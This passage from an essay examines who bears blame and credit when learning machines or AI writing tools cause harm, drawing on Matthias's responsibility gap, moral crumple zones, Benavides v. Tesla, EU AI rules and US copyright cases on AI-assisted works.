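Matthias starts from a traditional division of responsibility. If a machine works as its manufacturer specified, the operator answers for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer does. For example, someone who burns their house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. He argues that this division breaks down for machines that learn:

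1. It's only fair to hold people responsible for what they can sufficiently control, and they can't control what they can't predict.
2. Programmers used to write every instruction themselves. They can't read what a neural network has learned or check it for errors in the same way.
3. A learning machine's behaviour depends more and more on the places and people it encounters, which the programmer can't predict either.
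4. A machine that learns while working has to try things out, so it will inevitably make some mistakes.
5. Often no person can supervise the machine, because it is too fast or has information that they lack.
6. Society won't give up these machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

Matthias concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a growing class of machine actions. One of his examples is a robot pet that learns to gallop because galloping uses less battery power, and then runs into a child.

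The café arm could be a similar case. Suppose the man's carer usually puts his drink on the left, and over several months the software has learned to expect it there. It learned this from drinks the maker never saw, and the man didn't mean to teach it anything.

The argument's second step mostly holds, because developers still can't read a large neural network as they would read ordinary code. But many current products adapt by storing preferences, which a developer can inspect and limit, rather than by retraining their networks during use. The fifth step is also weaker for an arm that moves slowly enough for its user to react.

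### Can makers and deployers fill the gap?

One reply is that a machine's makers and deployers can be responsible for the risk it poses even if they can't predict the particular accident. Suppose tests show that the arm picks the wrong object in 2% of reaches. If 1,000 people each use one for 50 reaches a day, the arms will make about 1,000 wrong reaches a day. If one in 10,000 of those injures someone, the maker should expect an injury about every ten days. Even without knowing who will be hurt, its engineers can decide whether to make the arm slow down near people.

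Matthias considers a version of this reply in a footnote. He says that knowing 97% of lifts work almost optimally doesn't guarantee against errors, so it doesn't settle who is responsible for one. But we don't usually require such a guarantee before blaming people. We blame a drunk driver for taking the risk, even though they don't know which pedestrian they will hit. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly advertising its dangers.

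Other critics say there is no new gap, because accidents have always happened without anyone being at fault. In an example from Matthias himself, a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society covers the loss through taxes or insurance.

Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of his argument, which makes the gap look wider. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that some kinds of legal liability require only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention. So a court could order the arm's maker to compensate the waiter without finding anyone blameworthy.

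The replies are mostly convincing. If the maker tested the arm carefully and limited its speed, and the man used it properly, it seems right to call the scald an accident and compensate the waiter. But this is true only if the maker tried seriously to find out what could go wrong. If "we couldn't have predicted it" were always a good excuse, companies would have a reason to test less.

### The moral crumple zone

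Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots should have pushed the nose down, but he pulled it up, which made the wings lose lift.

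The pilots did make a serious mistake, but the plane's design made it harder to correct. Neither could feel through his control stick what the other was doing, and at one point they were pushing and pulling in opposite directions. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it made the readings valid again, so the warning came back. Airbus had also known about the sensors' icing problem and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. Elish says American news reports put the pilots' confusion first and mentioned the sensors much later.

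Soon after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving.

The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and investigators traced them to its software. Elish notes that these accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, following months of investigation. The technicians also could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned unless patients reported pain.

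It can be hard to tell a crumple zone from ordinary blame, because the operators in Elish's cases often did make mistakes. We therefore have to ask what they could reasonably have done with the information and time they had. In the café, other customers would see a man with his hand on a joystick and a robotic arm hitting a teapot. They might well assume he had steered it there, and he might believe this too. Elish warns that people who think they are at fault may not use their legal rights.

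### Meaningful human control

A natural response is to keep a person in charge. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who try to define it, argue that having a human "in the loop" isn't enough, because a person who only presses a button when a light comes on may have no useful information or alternatives. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

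The first, called tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Their example is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photos. It would therefore have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The café arm could fail in the same way. It might reliably pick the right cup without detecting the people nearby, so it would be safe only when nobody was in the way. Engineers could test this by putting a dummy hand in the arm's path and checking whether it stops.

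The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the maker's engineers know that the arm often guesses wrong when two cups are close together, but assume that the user is responsible for watching it. The user accepts that he is responsible but doesn't know about these errors. The condition isn't met because no single person understands both things.

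The remedy is to train users and to design the arm so that they can learn its limits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that operators have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty not to make that check unreasonably difficult. The maker could meet its duty by having the arm show which cup it has chosen before it moves.

These conditions are more useful for finding bad arrangements before an accident than for dividing blame after one. An engineer who fully understands the arm would satisfy the tracing condition, but could still deserve 10% or 90% of the blame. People can also disagree about which reasons are relevant and how reliably a system has to respond to them.

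### What "copilot" implies

Companies often call an AI assistant a "copilot". *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, defends the word because a copilot works under the direction of a pilot, who makes the critical decisions and has final responsibility. It recommends designing AI systems the same way.

But a human copilot is also a trained pilot who can fly the plane, is expected to watch for the captain's mistakes and speak up about them, and can be held to account for their own. The article mentions the Tenerife airport disaster of 1977, in which junior crew members' reluctance to challenge their captain contributed to the deadliest accident in aviation history. The word "copilot" can therefore suggest that the user is in charge, but also that a competent colleague is keeping watch, which may lead the user to pay less attention.

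This may have happened with George McGee, the driver in a fatal Tesla crash in 2019. According to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025), an expert witness said McGee had thought of the car as his copilot. He understood "copilot" in the reassuring sense, while Tesla's lawyers argued that he was in charge.

The article itself explains why it's hard for people to stay in charge. In one classic study, even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. People also find it hard to take over suddenly when they haven't been following what the machine was doing. So putting users in charge gives them a duty they may not be able to carry out. Calling the café arm a copilot would be especially misleading, because the software had more control over the movement than the man did.

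### Whom do people blame?

Psychologists have tested how people divide blame between drivers and automated cars. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018; final version 2020) described crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One was the main driver and the other could step in, and either could be a person or a machine.

In some stories, the main driver was going the right way and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. People put most of the blame on the second driver, whether it was a person or a machine. The results of the first experiment imply average blame ratings of about 82 out of 100 when the second driver was a machine and 86 when it was a person, compared with about 20 for the driver who had done nothing wrong.

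In other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both made a mistake. People blamed the human more than the machine in these cases, by about 17 points in the first experiment and 13 in the second. They also blamed a machine less when it shared control with a person. Blame ratings were 76 for a fully autonomous car, 60 for a machine that was the main driver with a human backup, and 49 for a machine that was the backup. The difference disappeared in a third experiment, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

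The café accident is closer to the wrongful swerve, because the man was steering the right way and the software overrode him. If people knew this, they would probably blame the machine and its maker. But Awad and colleagues told participants exactly what each driver had done, and nobody watching a blended movement can see what the person and the software each contributed. If the customers assume the man also made a mistake, they may put more of the blame on him.

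Beckers and colleagues studied whether people excuse a driver who had little chance of avoiding a crash. They gave 250 people a story in which a partly automated car suddenly signalled its driver to take over. In different versions, the driver was paying attention, had chosen to do something else such as looking for a podcast, or had let their mind wander. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less aware and less able to take over, but they didn't blame the driver any less. They blamed the driver far more than the car or its manufacturer.

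Blaming the driver is sometimes reasonable. Someone who reads the news at the wheel has chosen to become less able to react, just as a drunk driver has. Blame is harder to justify when a driver's mind wanders after a long, uneventful trip, because that is a predictable effect of asking people to supervise a machine. Yet participants blamed both kinds of distracted driver about equally.

Because these were short written stories and jurors hear weeks of evidence, the results are a better guide to how people react to a news report than to how a court will decide.

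### Feeling in control

A person's feeling of control might be evidence of how much control they had. Researchers can ask people about this feeling or measure it indirectly, using an effect called intentional binding. In *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (2002), Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras had people press a key that produced a tone a quarter of a second later. People perceived the key press as slightly later than it was and the tone as slightly earlier, so the gap between them felt shorter. When a magnetic pulse made their fingers twitch instead, the gap felt longer. Many researchers therefore took a shorter perceived gap as a sign that someone felt they had caused the effect on purpose.

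Two studies from 2012 used this measure to test automated assistance. Berberian and colleagues had people avoid other aircraft in a flight simulator and found that binding weakened as the automation did more of the work. Coyle and colleagues tested software that helped people move a pointer to a target. A little help made no clear difference, but binding weakened once the help passed a certain level. This suggests that a designer could add some assistance without making people feel they had lost control.

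Researchers dispute whether binding measures this feeling. In another 2012 experiment, Buehner found that the gap also felt shorter when a machine pressed the key, which suggests that people may perceive any cause and its effect as closer together. Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, found a similar effect when people in virtual reality only watched a hand press a button. Binding may therefore partly reflect a belief that one event caused another, regardless of who or what acted.

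Even a perfect measure of how much control someone felt wouldn't show how much they had. Some of the people who steered Dragan and Srinivasa's robot arm didn't realise that it had taken over. If the arm had hurt someone, they might have sincerely accepted the blame for a movement they weren't controlling. Someone who felt no control might still have been able to press a stop button.

### Benavides v. Tesla

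The 2019 crash led to one of the clearest examples of a court dividing responsibility between a driver and the maker of an automated system. The facts come mainly from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida.

McGee was driving his Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that kind of road and took the car to 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing nearby. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was badly injured.

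Much of the evidence counted against McGee. He told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, and later agreed that it was his job to stop at signs. Over three months, the system had locked him out 23 times for inattention, and he had often regained access by pulling over, putting the car in park and starting again.

But there was also evidence against Tesla. The car had detected the stop sign, the parked Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alarm or apply the emergency brakes. The manual said that Autopilot's steering was only for highways and similar roads, yet Tesla let drivers turn it on elsewhere. The company had also recorded McGee misusing Autopilot but had not significantly restricted him.

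Before the trial, Tesla argued that McGee was solely responsible. Stempel (2025) reports that Judge Beth Bloom disagreed, partly because McGee had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She let the jury consider whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had given enough warning.

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages (Reuters, 2025). McGee wasn't a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). It adds that if McGee had been hurt and had sued Tesla himself, the same shares of fault would have left him with nothing in most states.

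The verdict isn't final. *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (Stempel, 2026) quotes Tesla's argument that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". But Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla then appealed. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that in November the company again blamed the driver's recklessness.

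The jury blamed the driver twice as much as the company, which fits the experiments. But it still held the company partly responsible, so a user's carelessness doesn't necessarily protect a maker whose design made that carelessness more likely or more dangerous. The man in the café has a much stronger case than McGee, because he was paying attention and steering the right way.

### European rules

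The EU's AI Act tries to prevent this kind of harm by regulating design. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. If the café arm is a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment, the later date applies.

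Awareness of automation bias may not help much. A user who knows about it still can't stop an arm that reaches the teapot before he can react. If companies comply with Article 14 mainly by adding warnings, it could create a moral crumple zone, because a company could point to the warning and blame the user. The requirement that people can override and stop the system is more useful, as long as they have time to do it.

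The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court can consider the effects of its ability to keep learning after it is sold. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that go on sale after that date.

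Under the directive, a maker can't reduce what it owes a victim because somebody else contributed to the harm. Suppose the waiter's injury is worth €30,000, and a court finds that the arm was defective but the man was 67% responsible. If the maker paid only for its own share, as Tesla did for the compensation in Florida, it would owe €9,900. Under the directive, it would owe the full €30,000, though national law might let it recover some of this from the man. The waiter's own carelessness could still reduce the amount.

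The directive also helps people who can't see inside the software. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, so a breach of Article 14 could eventually help a victim win compensation. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

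But a wrong guess isn't automatically a defect. The maker could argue that no assistive arm can always predict which cup someone wants. The waiter would do better to argue that a safe arm should slow down near people and hot drinks, or give way when its user pushes firmly in the other direction.

### What the logs would need to show

To decide the café case fairly, an investigator would need to separate the man's movement from the software's, so the arm would have to record several things as they happened.

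| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Joystick position | Which way was the man steering, and did he change direction? |
| The software's probability for each cup and its share of control | How confident was the wrong guess, and how much did it affect the movement? |
| The arm's actual path, speed and force | Did the arm follow the blended command, or did a motor fail? |
| What the camera detected | Did the software have enough information to avoid the teapot or the waiter? |
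| Alerts and use of the stop button | Did the man get a warning, and did he have time to react? |
| Software version, settings and learned preferences | Had an update, a technician or months of use changed the arm's behaviour? |

All the records need to use the same clock, because a half-second error could make it look as if the man moved left before the software did.

Suppose the log shows that he pushed right throughout, and that the arm gave no alert and hit the pot 0.6 seconds after it started moving left. He had almost no chance to prevent the accident, so he deserves little or no blame. The maker would deserve more blame if the camera had detected the waiter and the arm had kept moving. If the arm had given a clear warning five seconds earlier and he had ignored it, he would share some of the blame. If a technician had raised the speed above the recommended limit, some of the blame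 would shift to the technician.

Investigators could also replay his joystick movements with the software's share of control set to zero, to see whether the arm would still have hit the pot. The result would be useful but not conclusive, because people adjust their steering to what the arm does. He may have pushed so hard to the right only because the arm was going left.

Some of the evidence won't be in the arm. Its log can't show whether the man saw the waiter or what the technician told him about the arm's limits. The investigator would also need the maker's test results and earlier complaints to find out whether its engineers knew that the arm struggled with two cups. As in McGee's case, a record of earlier problems can count against both sides, because it may show that a user ignored warnings and that the company knew this and did nothing.

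The company that made the machine often controls its logs, even though it may have a lot to lose from them. At the Tesla trial, a witness said that nobody in the company's service department was allowed to retrieve Autopilot logs. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025) reports that Tesla's legal team wrote his sworn statement about the car's data, and that he admitted signing it without reviewing it thoroughly. Marquette University Law School also reports suggestions at the trial that Tesla had deleted data from the crash.

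The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months. It would be safer if the arm saved a copy that its owner could give to an investigator without the maker's help. Constant recording would capture everyone who sat near the man in a café, but the arm could avoid most of this by continually overwriting its camera footage and saving the last 30 seconds only after a collision or an emergency stop.

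## Authorship and credit in work made with AI

Records of who did what also matter for written work, where people argue over credit as well as blame. Suppose a volunteer for a village newsletter dictates a rough idea to an AI system: "something about the bakery closing after twenty years, everyone will miss the cinnamon buns". The system drafts an article that says the bakery is closing "perhaps because of unpaid bills", though he never mentioned bills and the baker is retiring. He says "warmer", then "shorter". When the system shortens the article, it cuts the word "perhaps" but keeps the claim about unpaid bills. He publishes the result under his own name.

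This is an example of co-creation, in which a person and an AI system both contribute to the content of a work and build on each other's contributions. The question "Who wrote it?" can mean at least four things here.

| Question | In the newsletter |
|---|---|
| Who produced the words? | The system produced nearly all of them |
| Who chose them? | The volunteer approved the article as a whole, but never considered the sentence about bills |
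| Who may claim credit? | He can claim the idea and some of the tone, but hardly the phrasing |
| Who answers for errors? | He does, and the newsletter may too |

Evidence about one question often doesn't settle the others. For example, the similarity bars in the writing editor discussed earlier help show who produced the words, but the volunteer could reword the false sentence completely and still be responsible for it. Working by voice may also leave more of the choices to the system, since people in Shi and Xue's pilot gave the system more fragmented prompts.

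### The AI ghostwriter effect

People often put their names to AI text that they don't feel is theirs. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, asked 30 people to produce four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and post them on a website. They wrote one themselves, and GPT-3 wrote the other three. Depending on the postcard, they could change up to 30 words, choose one of three versions, or only accept the text.

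Participants felt that all three kinds of AI postcard belonged more to the AI than the postcard they had written themselves did. They felt more in control when they could edit, but their sense of ownership didn't differ significantly between the three AI kinds. Yet for each kind, only six or seven of the 30 participants mentioned the AI in the author field. Some thought of the AI as a tool, and one said that people "would feel offended if they thought I couldn't be bothered".

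In a second study, 96 people each received one postcard supposedly written by an AI and one supposedly written by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, though GPT-3 had written both. This time they picked the authors from a list, and 71 people credited the AI while 79 credited Sasha. The paper reports this difference as highly significant, but its test statistic of 31.92 seems to be a mistake, because the test it names can't give more than 8 with these counts. The evidence that people credit a human ghostwriter more is therefore weaker than the reported result suggests.

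The bigger difference is between the two studies. About a fifth of people named the AI in the study where they had to think of it themselves, and about three-quarters did in the study where it was on a list. The studies differed in other ways too, but listing "AI" as an option on a form is an easy way to get more people to disclose that they used it.

A postcard is an unusual test of honesty because the name at the bottom mainly identifies the sender. People sign printed birthday cards without claiming to have written the verse. A byline on a newsletter article is a stronger claim of authorship, and a name on a student's essay is stronger still.

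### Remembering whose idea it was

Even people who want to disclose AI use may not remember it correctly. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think of five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the sea, and then write a sentence about each idea. A chatbot helped with half the ideas and half the sentences. About a week later, participants saw the sentences again and said where each idea and sentence had come from.

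| Who did what | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Own idea, own sentence | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI idea, own sentence | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own idea, AI sentence | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI idea, AI sentence | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People who had written up an AI's idea in their own words identified its source less often than the 50% expected from guessing. They usually thought the idea was theirs. They were about 80% confident on average, and no more confident when they were right.

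The pattern suggests that people inferred the source of an idea partly from the source of the sentence. Assuming that both came from the same place gives the right answer in the first and last rows and the wrong one in the middle two, so the high scores in the outer rows don't necessarily reflect good memory. Using a statistical model to separate memory from guessing, Zindulka and colleagues estimated that people who recognised an item remembered the source of its idea only 39% of the time.

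The newsletter article resembles the third row, because the volunteer had the idea and the system wrote it up. In that situation, participants credited the AI with their own idea about 36% of the time, so people can also lose credit they deserve because of bad memory. The volunteer would probably remember one article better than participants remembered 40 similar sentences. But someone who writes with AI every day will soon have far more than 40 sentences to mix up, and a saved history of prompts and drafts would be more reliable than their memory.

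### More blame than credit

The volunteer may get little credit if readers love the article but learn that an AI wrote it, yet he can expect the full blame if the baker complains. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues called this a credit–blame asymmetry in 2023. They argued that it can be justified, because credit usually depends on skill or effort, while carelessness is enough for blame. Using AI reduces the effort of writing an article but doesn't remove the duty to check it.

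In a 2024 experiment, Earp and colleagues asked 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore to judge someone who had produced something beneficial or harmful. The person had used a standard language model, a personalised model trained on their own earlier writing, or no AI. Participants generally gave more credit for good results to users of the personalised model than to users of the standard one. The type of model made no significant difference to blame for bad results, with a partial exception in China.

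So users seem to get more credit for a text when they have a personal connection to it, but the same amount of blame. They may not feel this connection themselves. In the postcard study, fine-tuning GPT-3 on people's own writing had no detectable effect on how much they felt the text was theirs, though the study was small.

The asymmetry also gives people a reason to hide their use of AI, because disclosing it lowers the credit they get and does little to protect them if something goes wrong.

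### Where US copyright law draws the line

Copyright gives an author the right to control who copies a work. It protects the way someone expresses an idea but not the idea itself, so anyone may write about a bakery closing. Most disputes about authorship of work made with AI depend on this distinction, because a person can put many ideas into a prompt and still leave the expression to the system.

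The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) concluded that prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them authors, at least with the technology then generally available. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes one of the Office's examples, a prompt for a cat in a robe and glasses, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The system still had to fill in gaps, despite the detail in the prompt.

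Revising a prompt repeatedly doesn't strengthen a user's claim to authorship, according to the US Copyright Office. A passage quoted by the National Law Review compares it to "re-rolling" dice. Jones Day's *Copyrightability of AI Outputs* (2025) adds that the Office doesn't consider picking one output from several a creative act either.

People can still own the parts they contribute. Copyright covers human writing or drawing that remains visible in the output, as well as creative changes to the output or arrangements of it. If the volunteer had dictated the whole article and the system had only tidied it, he would probably own most of the text. Saying "warmer" and "shorter" gives him no claim to the resulting sentences. PC Gamer's *AI-generated images still can't be copyrighted* mentions a comic book for which the Copyright Office protected the story and layout but not the AI images. It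 also mentions an AI-generated image that the Office registered in 2025 because the image contained enough human authorship.

The courts have settled the easiest case, in which no one claims human authorship. In 2018, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register an image and named his AI system as its creator. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025. PetaPixel's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear AI Image Copyright Case* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court's decision not to hear the appeal ended Thaler's case. That decision leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it. Mondaq's *Copyrighting AI And Art* (2026) points out that the appeals court explicitly left open how much human direction is enough for copyright, because Thaler had claimed none.

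*Allen v. Perlmutter* raises that question. Jason Allen entered at least 624 prompts into the image generator Midjourney, picked a result and edited it in Photoshop. The picture won a state art competition. The US Copyright Office offered to register his own changes if he gave up his claim to the underlying Midjourney image, but he refused and sued in 2024. Myers (2026) reports in *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* that the case was still pending in late November 2026 and that both sides had asked the judge to decide it without a trial.

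Allen relies on an 1884 Supreme Court case about the photographer Napoleon Sarony. He argues that Sarony counted as the author of a photograph despite using a machine and human assistants (IPWatchdog, *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work*, 2025).

In its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office argues that Sarony posed his subject and arranged the costume and light, whereas Allen acted more like a collector who commissions a painting and rejects several attempts. The evidence does not show that his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th. Allen also compared disclosing his prompts to explaining a magic trick and refused to do it, which makes it harder for him to prove how much of the image they determined.

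A newer case may be harder for the Office. Ankit Sahni took a photograph of a sunset and had AI software redraw it in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. He sued in May 2026 after the Office refused to register the result. Unlike Allen, Sahni started with his own picture, so the court may have to decide how much of it remains in the output.

A Chinese court has drawn the line elsewhere. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court decided that a man who had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman was the picture's author. The court held that his choice of prompts and settings, and his adjustments after seeing early results, reflected his own judgement. It ordered a blogger who had used the picture without permission to pay him 500 yuan. The decision doesn't bind other Chinese courts, and a court in Zhangjiagang later refused to protect AI images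 of a butterfly-shaped chair because the designer couldn't show how she had influenced them.

The US Copyright Office asks whether the user determined the details of the picture, while the Beijing court found it enough that the user's choices had guided it. Allen would have a much better chance of getting copyright under the Beijing court's approach.

### Answering for words you didn't write

The volunteer may hold copyright in almost none of the article and still be liable if it defames someone, because copyright depends on where the expression came from and defamation law is mainly about who published a false and damaging statement. A newspaper can be liable for a reader's letter that none of its staff wrote. Saying that the AI wrote the article is unlikely to be enough of a defence, though the volunteer might have one depending on the country and how careful he was.

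The same principle applies outside defamation. The lawyers who filed invented cases were held responsible for the brief because they had signed it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about refunds, although no employee had written the answer.

This is fair as long as the person could have checked. The responsibility gap discussed earlier is much smaller here than for a robot arm, because the volunteer could read the article before publishing it and knew he had never mentioned bills.

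Scientific journals tie credit to responsibility. Draxler and colleagues summarise the criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which require an author to contribute significantly to the work, draft or critically revise the text, approve the final version and take responsibility for it. An AI system can't take responsibility, and *Nature* is among the publications that have discouraged or prohibited listing one as an author. A person who takes responsibility for a paper but contributed only instructions such as "warmer" and "shorter" would struggle to meet the other criteria, so a paper could have no one who qualifies as its author even though someone has taken responsibility for it.

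### Self++

*Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) proposes a way to prevent people from losing authorship in extended reality, which includes virtual reality and digital objects overlaid on a real scene. The risk is greater there because the system can affect both what people see and what they do.

The proposal has three principles. Transparency means users can see the system's goal and level of confidence. Adaptivity means help increases or fades as users' skill changes. Negotiability means users can accept, challenge or reverse what the system does. Piumsomboon applies these principles to nine roles for an AI, from a tutor that guides a trainee electrician's hands to an "agentic worker" that drafts a work queue for an air traffic manager to approve. In another example, a doctor sees labels that distinguish the AI's prognosis from a colleague's.

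Self++ is an untested design framework, published as a perspective article in *Empathic Computing*. Piumsomboon describes it as a source of propositions that others could test. The labels seem like a good place to start. Researchers could repeat the memory experiment with labels on each idea and see whether people still claim the AI's ideas as their own a week later.

Self++ uses "authorship" more broadly than copyright law does, to mean that people act on their own decisions. The right to refuse or undo a suggestion protects this. But someone who can only approve or reject drafts has little more claim to the wording than Allen has to the image Midjourney generated.

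### Is AI like a camera?

The camera comparison works best against the idea that using a machine disqualifies someone from authorship. Photographers don't draw their pictures, and they often benefit from luck, such as a bird flying into the frame.

The comparison with photography works less well for a single prompt. A photographer can look through the viewfinder and move if the background is wrong. In one of the Copyright Office's examples, the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl-shaped jugs with different shapes, shades and eyes. The person who typed those words hadn't decided any of those details. Even if the software gave the same jug every time, the user still wouldn't have chosen how it looked.

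Selecting an image contributes something to the work, but less than the effort suggests. If each prompt produced four images, Allen's 624 prompts would have produced about 2,500. Picking one of them provides about as much information as answering 11 yes-or-no questions, and a detailed picture involves far more decisions than that. His prompts also added information, but nobody else can tell how much without seeing them.

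The opposite view is that the system's choices displace the user's. Zindulka and colleagues cite a study in which novice designers who used image generators came up with fewer, less varied and less original ideas. They also cite evidence that language models can influence the opinions of people who write with them. If the first draft shapes what a person wants, their satisfaction with the final version is weak evidence that it expresses their own idea. But human editors and collaborators also influence writers, and we usually still consider those writers authors.

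The comparison with a camera gets better as users gain control over individual details. Newer image models let people change one part of a picture with a plain instruction, such as making a coat red, and the government says in its filing that Allen's case doesn't concern these models. Someone who makes fifty such changes, each for a reason, comes much closer to what Sarony did in his studio. The volunteer could have gone through the article sentence by sentence in the same way, which would have given him a better claim to the wording and probably led him to notice the unpaid bills.
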